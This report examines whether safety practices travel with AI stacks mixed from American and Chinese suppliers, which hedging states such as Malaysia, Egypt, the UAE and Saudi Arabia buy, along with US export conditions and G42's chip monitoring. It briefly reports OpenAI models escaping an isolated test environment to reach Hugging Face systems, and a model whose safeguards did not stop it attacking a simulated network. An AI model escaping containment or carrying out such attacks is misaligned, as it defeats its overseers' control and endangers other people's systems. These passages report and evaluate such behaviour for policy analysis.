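# Do safety practices travel with AI technology imported by hedging states?

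## Background: how a country imports AI, and what a safety practice is

A government that wants to use artificial intelligence makes very little of it alone. It buys chips from one company, builds or rents a data centre, picks a model trained by a laboratory abroad, and pays someone to write the application that officials or citizens see. These layers make up a technology stack. A mixed stack is one whose layers come from suppliers in rival states, which in practice means the United States and China.

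Suppose a health ministry wants an assistant that answers patients' questions. It downloads a free Chinese model, installs it on American chips in a data centre in its own capital, and has a local firm adapt it to the national language. The Chinese developer may have tested the model before release, and the American chip company may have attached conditions to the sale, but neither helps run the assistant. The assistant then gives a patient dangerous advice, or helps somebody break into a hospital's network. Whose tests should have caught the problem, whose rules did the user break, and whom must the ministry tell?

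The ministry is invented, but purchases like these are common. According to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. Downloads are at best a rough guide to where the models are used. Anyone with enough hardware can run them privately, so, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, nobody has the full picture.

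### The layers, and three ways a model arrives

*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (The White House, 2025) is the executive order that set up a programme to sell American AI abroad. It lists the layers of a full package: chips and servers, with storage, cloud services and networking; data pipelines; models; security measures; and applications for uses such as education or health care. For most purposes, four layers are enough: chips, data centre and cloud, model, and application. A different company can own each layer, and the operator, the ministry or company that runs the finished system for its users, may own none.

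Safety practices mostly concern the model, so a great deal depends on how the model gets into the country.

A model can be hosted, meaning that it stays on its developer's servers and the ministry sends it questions over a network and receives answers. The developer can watch the traffic, filter it and close an account. Lim and Wen (2026) note in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that the top American models are mostly closed in this way, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open. Access to a hosted model can also stop. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign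 by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

A ministry can also get a model through a cloud company, which may resell access to a closed model or run an open one on its own machines. The ministry's contract is then with the cloud company. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that a customer using an open model on a foreign firm's cloud still depends on that firm.

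Or the ministry can download the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its output, and run them itself. A model whose weights can be downloaded is called open-weight. Developers and journalists often call such models "open source", but People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. Developers usually keep the training data and code private. The download may be free, but running the model costs money. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, which is one reason American chips are used to run Chinese models.

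The same Chinese model can arrive by any of these routes, so its origin alone indicates little about which practices come with it. *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) makes this point about data, arguing that a Chinese developer's hosted service deserves at least as much scrutiny as any offshore processor, while running the weights in-house removes the question of where the data goes. Running the model in-house does not settle how it behaves.

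### Why states mix suppliers

Scholars of international relations call the underlying habit hedging. Evelyn Goh's *Meeting the China challenge*, a study of Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, describes hedging as what states do when they cannot decide on a more straightforward policy of balancing (joining one power to resist another), bandwagoning (falling in behind a power) or neutrality. They cultivate a middle position that spares them from choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. In her account, Southeast Asian states feared both Chinese domination and American withdrawal. They encouraged the United States to act as a counterweight to China, engaged China closely in the hope that it would come to follow international rules, and tried to give several large powers a stake in the region's stability.

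Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, treats hedging as a kind of insurance that states take out when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, he counts a state as hedging only if it simultaneously makes an active show of taking no side, spreads its economic and strategic ties widely, and pursues measures that deliberately counteract one another, such as deferring to a power on one matter and defying it on another. The last requirement goes further than Goh's definition. Kuik observes that governments almost never call their own policy hedging, partly because the word sounds two-faced and partly because announcing it would signal distrust, so outsiders have to infer it from what a state does.

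For AI, we judge hedging by procurement. A hedging state keeps working ties with both powers and buys AI from both American and Chinese suppliers. This standard is looser than Kuik's because the state need not be seeking insurance. A ministry may have taken a Chinese model only because it was free, but the stack is just as mixed. A hedging state also doesn't have to mix suppliers at every layer. Kuik (2024) compared choices about 5G mobile networks in *Southeast Asian Responses to U.S.-China Tech Competition* and found that the region's key states all hedged, although Vietnam and to some extent Singapore kept China out of the network itself while cooperating with it in other areas.

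*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, describes hedging as one of four strategies. A state can specialise in something others cannot do without, as the Netherlands has through ASML's chip-printing machines. It can align with one superpower, or share resources and rules with other states, as the EU does. Or it can hedge by combining technology from several foreign providers into a hybrid stack. Chatham House distinguishes hedging from alignment, which it calls a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. But a hedging state needs engineers who can make rival products work together, and it may draw suspicion from every side.

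Actual countries fit these categories less neatly. Chatham House uses the United Arab Emirates as its example of alignment, but Kuik lists it as a hedger. Chatham House also presents Japan as a model hedger, but the Japanese stack it describes consists of Nvidia chips, American clouds and Japanese firms. This spreads the risk among vendors, but the stack is not mixed because it contains nothing Chinese.

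Self-sufficiency would mean making every layer at home, which hardly any state can do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about ninety percent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, and that the cost of keeping up with the leaders grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They think smaller states can realistically control where a model runs, on what data and under what rules, but can't train models at the leaders' pace. The health ministry has roughly this kind of partial control.

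Some hedging states have more to bargain with. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) uses the term "technological swing states" for middle powers that combine technical capacity with room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. That capacity may be in research, a key position in supply chains, infrastructure such as data centres and submarine cables, or influence over technical standards. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India, and describes strategies of delaying commitment while hedging, aligning selectively, and mediating between rival sets of norms. South Korea sent over half its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 while remaining an American ally, so siding decisively with either power would have done it serious harm.

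Tran's argument is also relevant to safety. Even a model's developers cannot fully explain how it arrives at an output, so authority passes to those who certify and audit models and demand disclosure. A state with the skill to do these things gains influence, but many hedging states lack that skill and can buy from both sides without being able to check what they bought.

### Three safety practices, and the difference from security

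A safety evaluation tests what harm a model can do or help with, and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards limit harmful behaviour, and they can be trained into the model by its developer or added around it by somebody as filters and monitoring. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an evaluation of Kimi K3 that British and American government testers published in July 2026. The testers had the model attack a simulated corporate network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. The model reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

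A usage policy is a supplier's rules on what customers may do with its product, such as a ban on writing malware. An incident report is a notice to an authority, a customer or the public that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. OpenAI issued one in July 2026, disclosing that several of its models had got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and had reached Hugging Face's production systems.

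All three practices are meant to protect people from what a model does, whereas a security requirement protects the technology itself from theft, diversion or intrusion. The White House's export order, for example, requires every package to include "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems", but its list of required components has no safety evaluation. A model kept in a secure data centre can still give patients dangerous advice. The Kimi K3 test was about hacking, but it was a safety evaluation because it measured what the model could do to other people's networks. A check on whether intruders could steal a model from a data centre would concern security.

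### Four carriers

For a developer's practice to reach a ministry abroad, something has to carry it there. There are four candidates.

**The model's own training.** The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment, and in monitoring after deployment. Only the safeguards from training are in the weights, so only they travel with the weights, at least until someone retrains the model. Developers do not treat them as sufficient. Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and advises setting explicit constraints where an application needs firm boundaries. When the weights are downloaded, the operator has to set those constraints.

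Some safety practices, such as filters, monitoring and account suspension, are part of the supplier's service and exist only while the supplier, or a cloud company in its place, runs the model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. A developer can't monitor use in the same way when someone else runs the weights. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

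A contract for a hosted model can oblige the customer to follow a usage policy and the supplier to give notice of faults. Open-weight licences tend to impose far fewer obligations. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence and Alibaba its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which both allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Moonshot added a condition to the licence for the earlier Kimi K2, but it does not address harm and only requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model.

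**A law or an agreement between states.** The supplier's home state can attach duties to what the supplier does abroad. The importing state can put duties on the operator, and the two governments can agree on terms. The American directive of June 2026 showed how fast home-state law can take effect in other countries. But that directive governed access, and a duty to test a model or report an accident is harder to enforce from a distance.

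### When a practice has travelled

A practice has travelled to a deployment if three things are true:

1. It applies to this deployment, meaning this version of the model, with its local adaptation, in this use.
2. Someone is obliged to carry it out, whether the developer, the cloud company or the operator.
3. Someone in the importing state can find out whether they did.

This test is demanding because protection that works without any obligation counts towards the first condition but is not enough to pass. For example, a model whose developer trained it to refuse requests for malware will often refuse them in the ministry's data centre too. But if the local firm's retraining weakens the refusals, no one has a duty to notice. Passing the test also does not show that a practice is any good, since an operator might faithfully carry out a useless evaluation and publish the result.

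The government assessment of Kimi K3 shows how a safety practice can transfer only in part. The ministry's staff can read the test results, but the ministry hasn't taken up the practice of testing from the governments that did it. If the ministry runs the model unaltered, the findings apply fairly directly. Once the local firm has adapted the model, the findings describe a somewhat different system, and the assessment doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests.

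## What hedging states actually run

News that a country is "building its AI on Huawei" may refer to a minister's speech, a signed contract or a system already in use. A safety practice could protect users only when a system is in use, so it matters whether each layer has been announced, contracted or deployed. In Malaysia, the best-documented case, the speeches, contracts and deployed systems have not matched.

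### Malaysia

In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, said that her country would be the first to switch on Huawei's Ascend AI servers "at national scale". Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to the American company Nvidia's. In her prepared remarks she promised 3,000 units by 2026 and a model from DeepSeek, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the day after she made them, without giving a reason.

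The trade ministry then disowned the project, describing it as a private initiative between Huawei and a local firm, Skyvast, that was not part of any intergovernmental agreement or national programme (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*). A Huawei representative denied that the company had sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia or that the government had bought any, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by the Taipei Times.

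A system was running, however. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs* describes the launch event, where the system on show was a cloud service that Skyvast ran on one server with eight Ascend chips, hosting DeepSeek's open model. The early adopters included the Prime Minister's Office, the communications ministry and a public university. The 3,000 chips were a plan that Skyvast and a Chinese firm, Leadyo, presented that day. The size of the plan is uncertain, since one of the Malaysian reports gives the figure as 3,000 servers, which would hold 24,000 chips at eight per server.

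Huawei's denial could be true and the eight-chip server could still exist if Skyvast got the chips from another seller or on loan, but no public account explains where they came from. It is also unknown whether the Prime Minister's Office ever used the service for real work, or whether the server still runs. The retraction withdrew the state's backing but did not necessarily shut down the server. Any safety practice meant to reach those early users would have depended on Skyvast, because the government had just announced that the system was not its programme.

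A second project does belong to the Malaysian government, which plans to spend RM2 billion (about $494 million) on "sovereign" AI, meaning AI whose data and infrastructure stay under national control. Kannan (2026), in *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*, reports that the state-owned operator Telekom Malaysia won a public tender to manage the infrastructure. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had earlier voiced concern about the US CLOUD Act, under which American courts can make American companies hand over data they store abroad. The project is supposed to keep government, military and intelligence data out of reach. These aims cover who can access the data but not how the models that process it should behave.

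In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for this project. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reprints the story, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C, which Washington had singled out the year before in a warning about its export rules. Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026) stresses that nobody had signed anything and that the number of chips was unclear. Before this, no foreign government had openly preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones.

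*Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story, reports that one of Bloomberg's sources said the Malaysian government regarded the choice as purely commercial. That may well be true, but a government under American pressure would also have good reason to describe a Chinese purchase that way.

Kannan notes that Telekom Malaysia already uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network, but that the AI computing service now available to its customers runs on hardware from the American company Nvidia. This is the firmest fact available about the chips behind Malaysia's national operator, and it runs counter to the headlines.

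Officials from Malaysia's National Security Council were due in Washington later that September, and the government was considering another tender in which Nvidia and its American rival AMD could compete. Neither government appears to have announced the result. By 1 December 2026 it was still not publicly known which chips the project would use.

Nvidia's chips had meanwhile become harder to obtain, just as Malaysia was deciding whether to buy Huawei's. In November the Trump administration issued a rule that restricts chip exports to overseas data centres through which Chinese companies train their models. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), the rule also requires companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American licences for the most advanced chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification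 on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade minister planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had formally set them out.

Anwar has since kept both options open in his public statements. In an interview covered by The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026), he denied tilting towards either power and promised to keep working with Chinese firms. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies ship their Malaysian-made chips only to the United States, but would not impose it on Chinese companies. That concession covers exports from Malaysian factories and does not settle which chips Telekom Malaysia installs.

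Huawei's influence doesn't depend entirely on the tender. Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026) reports that the communications minister welcomed the company's plan to train 30,000 Malaysians and develop 200 local AI partners within three years. Local firms like these do much of the work of adapting and operating imported models. If the plan succeeds, many of them will have learned that work from Huawei, whoever supplies the government's chips.

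### Egypt

Egypt put the two powers in competition for one government contract. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build data centres for the Egyptian state. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026) reports that Huawei offered 1,408 of its newer Ascend 950-series chips for training models and 600 more, possibly of an older type, for running them. Huawei promised to finish in twelve months. The order would match only a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors. It would still have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, which suggests that little Chinese AI hardware was running abroad by then.

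The bid also covered applications. Huawei and its partner iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company, offered to recognise vehicles and individuals by checking them against a national population database. The US State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid. Bloomberg could not establish what the Americans would offer, or whether the US government would restrict any uses of the technology.

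On 8 September, a week after President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo, three companies signed agreements for what they called Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre, built on Nvidia technology. Cassava Technologies, an African technology group, will operate the centre and rent out its chips. Vodafone's business arm will supply cloud services and customers, and the Egyptian firm Elsewedy Electric will handle power and construction (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). None of the three companies is American, so the system is American only in its chips.

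Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, treats the $1 billion centre as a victory over Huawei. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Egypt has not said that the centre replaces the tender Huawei bid for, and it could use both. Lee gives the centre's size as 200 megawatts, while Williams gives an initial capacity of 20 megawatts. Whitehead (2026), in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*, reports that Egypt was also preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups.

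Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* mentions an earlier agreement for Huawei to launch Egypt's first public cloud service in Cairo, along with an Arabic language model. An Egyptian agency could therefore use Chinese cloud services for one task and Nvidia chips for another. It is not publicly known which models either would run for the government.

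### The Gulf, and whether the UAE hedges

The UAE's ambassador has said, "We are not hedging." That is consistent with Chatham House's view that the country is aligned with Washington, but not with Kuik's view.

The ambassador has a strong case on chips. Lee reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42, the state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and to HUMAIN, its Saudi counterpart. Under the deals the Trump administration had announced that May, the two countries would get tens of thousands of advanced American chips, and perhaps more than a million, though shipments still needed licences. The UAE gave security commitments in return. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, adds that in July 2026 Washington moved the UAE into the export category reserved for close allies, although this report is second-hand. Huawei's 2,008 chips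 for Egypt are very few by comparison.

A country can keep all its promises about American chips and still run a Chinese-derived model on them. K2 Think, a reasoning model that a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released in September 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. The Chinese search company Baidu also signed research partnerships on cloud computing and self-driving cars with Emirati and Saudi organisations in 2023.

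Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "hedging" means. Kuik's definition requires a show of neutrality, and an ambassador who publicly denies hedging is hardly making one. But governments almost never admit to hedging, so a denial is weak evidence that a state doesn't hedge. In its procurement, the UAE strongly favours American hardware but uses models from both countries. Whose safety practices apply depends on this mix of models, not on the ambassador's statement.

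Saudi Arabia more openly uses both Chinese and American technology. Lee's outlet, Alhurra, has counted dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018. In 2020, Huawei agreed with Saudi Arabia to develop AI for Arabic text and speech, and Alibaba's cloud company works on smart-city projects there. The largest contract with a published value is a 2022 joint venture with SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, worth $206 million. Lee calls the Chinese engagement "broader than it is deep", since much of it concerns surveillance and city management, while American companies supply far more computing power.

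Chinese models may be more deeply embedded than that phrase suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Aramco, the state oil company, had installed DeepSeek in its main data centre. Installing a model this way doesn't require a large contract, so a count of deals could easily miss it.

### Indonesia and Brazil

In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat rents out Nvidia computing power through a subsidiary, Lintasarta. In November 2024, Indosat and the technology company GoTo launched Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian-language models. The early versions were built on models from SEA-LION, a Singaporean project that adapts open-weight models to the region's languages. Those SEA-LION models were based on two American models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, but the project has since released a version based on Qwen, a Chinese model. An Indonesian operator that kept up with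 SEA-LION's releases could move from an American to a Chinese model without changing suppliers.

Brazil appears to be splitting its AI purchases between separate machines. The Next Web reports that it is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American. Each might run a model from the same country as its chips. A state can hedge this way without mixing the two countries' technology in one system, and its difficulty would then be maintaining two separate sets of safety practices.

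### The deployments side by side

The table rates the evidence for each entry. "Strong" means a signed agreement, an official decision or the developer's own documentation. "Moderate" means a press report that identifies the companies or officials involved, or draws on documents. "Weak" means anonymous or second-hand information. The rows for the UAE and Saudi Arabia combine purchases from several systems, because no public source connects the layers of any single system.

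| Country and system | Chips | Cloud | Model | Operator | Stage and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: Skyvast's AI service | Eight Huawei Ascend (May 2025, moderate) | Skyvast (May 2025, moderate) | DeepSeek (May 2025, moderate) | Skyvast (May 2025, moderate) | Launched, present state unknown; Developing Telecoms |
| Malaysia: existing AI computing service | Nvidia (September 2026, moderate) | Telekom Malaysia, partly on Huawei equipment (September 2026, moderate) | Not public | Telekom Malaysia (September 2026, moderate) | Running; Kannan |
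| Malaysia: RM2 billion sovereign project | Ascend 910C under study (September 2026, weak) | Telekom Malaysia (September 2026, moderate) | Not public | Telekom Malaysia (September 2026, moderate) | Operator chosen, no chip supplier announced; Kannan, Stan |
| Egypt: government data centres | Huawei Ascend offered (August 2026, moderate) | Huawei offered (August 2026, moderate) | Not public | Not public | Bid, no result announced; The Next Web |
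| Egypt: Cassava data centre | Nvidia (September 2026, strong) | Vodafone Business (September 2026, strong) | Not public | Cassava (September 2026, strong) | Contracted; Williams |
| UAE: several systems | American, for G42 (November 2025, strong) | Core42, part of G42 (July 2026, weak) | K2 Think, from Qwen (September 2025, strong) | G42 (November 2025, moderate) | Chip exports authorised, model released; Lee, Adeli |
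| Saudi Arabia: several systems | American, for HUMAIN (November 2025, strong) | Alibaba Cloud, for smart cities (September 2026, moderate) | DeepSeek at Aramco (July 2025, moderate) | HUMAIN and Aramco, separately (2025, moderate) | Chip exports authorised, model installed; Lee, The Wall Street Journal |
| Indonesia: Indosat's services | Nvidia (2024, moderate) | Lintasarta (2024, moderate) | Sahabat-AI, from Gemma and Llama (November 2024, strong) | Indosat and GoTo (November 2024, moderate) | Running; the companies' announcements |

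Skyvast's service is the only government-facing system in the table with a public entry in every column. Its chips and model are both Chinese, so it is not a mixed stack. The clearest mix within one running system is at Telekom Malaysia, where Nvidia chips run in a cloud network that uses Huawei equipment. The model used there is unknown.

Complete packages of AI technology from either China or the United States are rare. By August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal, and the American programme for exporting full packages had not produced one either. Even in China, the developers DeepSeek and Moonshot still run on Nvidia hardware, according to The Next Web. Running a Chinese model on American chips is therefore a normal engineering choice, and operators abroad can make it without a geopolitical motive.

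### How much the world uses each side's models

Country cases cannot show how common any of this is. The available statistics measure downloads, traffic or spending, and each favours a different supplier.

Download counts favour China because they leave out hosted models, the main products of the leading American companies. They are also a poor measure of use. A company whose servers fetch a fresh copy of a model each time they start can add thousands of downloads, while a ministry that downloads a model once and serves a million citizens adds one. The two Hugging Face counts of China's share, 17.1 percent and later 41 percent, may differ because Chinese models became more popular, because the counting differed, or both.

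Traffic data, which measure use rather than downloads, give a more modest picture. *State of AI*, a 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers about 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2 percent of weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and the study excludes requests sent straight to a supplier and models run on private servers.

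Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing services. Its estimates also draw on data from its own products, so they are more likely to capture people who use a chatbot than a ministry that runs DeepSeek's weights in its own data centre.

Synergy Research Group estimated that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together received more than 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud services in 2025. That figure includes the large American home market and every kind of computing, from e-mail to payroll, so it is a poor guide to AI in any particular hedging state.

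These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a Brazilian company that runs Qwen on Amazon's servers adds to both China's share of models and America's share of cloud spending. None of these sources counts such combinations, so we can't tell from them how many mixed stacks exist.

Even less is known about what governments run. The public learned of Huawei's Egyptian bid because a reporter saw the documents, and of Malaysia's interest in the 910C because unnamed people familiar with the matter talked to Bloomberg. Lee found that the terms of many Chinese deals in the Gulf remain undisclosed. Even Cassava's agreement, which was signed and publicised, names the chip supplier, the builder and the cloud company but no model. Suppliers and ministers have reasons to advertise chips, which are expensive and politically charged, whereas a government can adopt a free model without a purchase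 order. But anyone who wants to match a safety evaluation to a government's system needs to know which model and version it runs.

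## Conditions attached to chips and government export deals

The public seldom learns which model a foreign ministry runs, but an exporting government can follow advanced chips more closely because selling them abroad often requires its permission. It could attach safety conditions to that permission, such as requiring buyers to test their models or promise to report accidents before any hardware ships. The conditions that the United States published in 2025 and 2026 are mostly security requirements, governing where the chips are, who may use them and who owns the companies involved. The clearest exception is a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's G42.

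### The American export programme

The programme that the White House ordered in 2025 opened for applications on 1 April 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce invited consortia of companies to propose packages covering all five layers in the order (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Consortia do not need a buyer when they apply. If the department approves a package, American officials can offer it to foreign governments, and the companies may get priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance.

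The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) contains the full rules, which do not require a safety evaluation of the model, a usage policy or a report when the system harms someone. The table sorts the main conditions by what they protect. A "country of concern" is a legal category that includes China.

| Condition in the April 2026 notice | What it protects |
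|---|---|
| At least 51 percent American content, by value, in the hardware (Commerce can make exceptions) | American industry |
| No member, subcontractor or local partner based in or controlled from a country of concern | Security |
| Models at least 51 percent American-owned, or open-weight models that a majority-American company adapts and supports | American industry, security |
| No open-weight models from developers in countries of concern | Security, American industry |
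| Disclosure of hardware from suppliers in countries of concern | Security |
| A description of privacy and security measures, and of the standards they meet | Security, users' data |
| Information on export controls and the consortium's compliance programme | Security |
| An account of who will build, own, operate and support the package | None of these directly, though a safety rule would need it |

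The cybersecurity layer comes closest to addressing safety. Officials will consider whether a package fits two publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or comparable frameworks suited to the market. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework sets out how an organisation should manage the risk of attacks on its systems. Special Publication 800-53B lists minimum controls, such as access rules and logging, at three levels based on how much damage a breach could do. A ministry that followed both would have a good record of who had logged in to its health assistant, but might not know that the assistant was giving dangerous advice.

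NIST's controls include incident reporting, but "incident" there essentially means a breach, or threatened breach, of an information system or its rules. NIST also publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which deals with harm that AI systems do to people, but Commerce did not cite it in the call for proposals.

Under "national security posture", the notice lists export controls, end uses, end users, cybersecurity and "other risk-mitigation considerations". An official who wanted to raise model safety might be able to do so under the last phrase, but an applicant who wrote nothing about it would still have submitted everything the notice requires.

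The notice's treatment of local firms may matter more to a hedging state. A consortium can rely on local partners to install, integrate and maintain its package. It usually does not have to name them, and only has to make sure that they are not based in or controlled from a country of concern. The notice does not require the local firm that adapts the health assistant to check whether its changes have weakened the model's safeguards.

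Commerce also did not ask for the developer's own evaluations of the model, which a consortium could hand over before it has a buyer. The other omissions have a practical defence, because a consortium with no buyer has no deployment to test yet.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November Commerce named the first 33 consortia. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which Salesforce, an American business-software company, offers AI agents that run on its own xGen models and on third-party models. A government choosing this package would have to ask which model it was getting before it could look for a safety evaluation.

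A package can be approved before anybody has bought it. Hedging states may find the next phase more useful, because from 30 November companies could apply for support for single deals without offering the full stack. A ministry might buy one American layer and get the rest elsewhere, if the rules on countries of concern allow it. Commerce would also know who the buyer was, so it could ask for tests of the system the buyer meant to run.

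### Chips for the Gulf

The U.S. Department of Commerce has attached more demanding conditions to chips than to packages. On 23 November 2026 it announced an agreement with Qatar to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term American agencies now use in place of AI. Up to 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

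The announced conditions are all security requirements, covering physical and remote access to the chips and checks on who the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls, will monitor compliance.

These conditions are a fairly well-designed way to get a practice across a border, because they apply to particular chips, recipients have to meet them, and an agency checks that they do. But that agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is in Washington, and the Commerce Department has not announced that Qatari regulators, let alone Qatari users, will see what BIS learns.

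The November 2025 approvals for G42 and its Saudi counterpart, HUMAIN, followed the same pattern. Each company could buy chips with the computing power of 35,000 GB300 processors, Nvidia's most advanced product at the time. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) quotes the condition that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In export control, reports normally cover where the goods are and who has them, rather than accidents.

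Washington has since dropped the licence requirement for some buyers in the UAE. BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, has allowed Emirati government agencies, two AI companies based in the UAE and a list of American companies to receive advanced chips without a licence since July 2026. Everyone else in the country still needs one. The exemption for agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, and the two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

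BIS will judge new applicants on American national security and foreign policy interests, including their ability to comply and their record of doing so. It does not list the behaviour of their models as a criterion. An Emirati health ministry could receive chips for its assistant without a licence, but a contractor running the assistant on its behalf would need its own approval. Dropping licences also leaves officials without a convenient place to add a safety condition later.

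### How G42 keeps track of American chips

G42 runs its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which exists to meet the conditions of export licences. When it received its export approval, G42 announced that the environment also had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

G42 has since said that it separates the regulated machines from its other systems, and that it screens staff and authorises them individually before they can reach the machines, in person or over a network. It also says it monitors and logs activity continuously. The controls draw on NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue on which the American export programme's minimum controls are based.

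In February 2026 G42 said it intended to add a Common Operating Picture, which would let American officials see how it uses the chips. The system would first verify where the chips are and who physically controls them. It would then continuously show where G42 had deployed them and whether the use was authorised. Cryptographic records would track computing work down to individual tokens, and regulators would have an agreed channel for contacting the company.

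It is unclear how much of this is running. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot in which the tracking already happens in real time. In March 2026, however, the US State Department called the regulated environment operational but said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the Common Operating Picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The pilot may have started since then.

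The tracking is also voluntary, as Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a congressional committee in February (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Unless a licence makes the tracking compulsory, G42 has no obligation to continue even this security measure.

The two governments discussed the system at a working group on 26 March. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, an article written with the help of AI, lists the subjects as export controls, investment screening and technology protection. Officials from the US departments of State, Commerce, Energy, War and Treasury attended. The published agenda does not include model testing.

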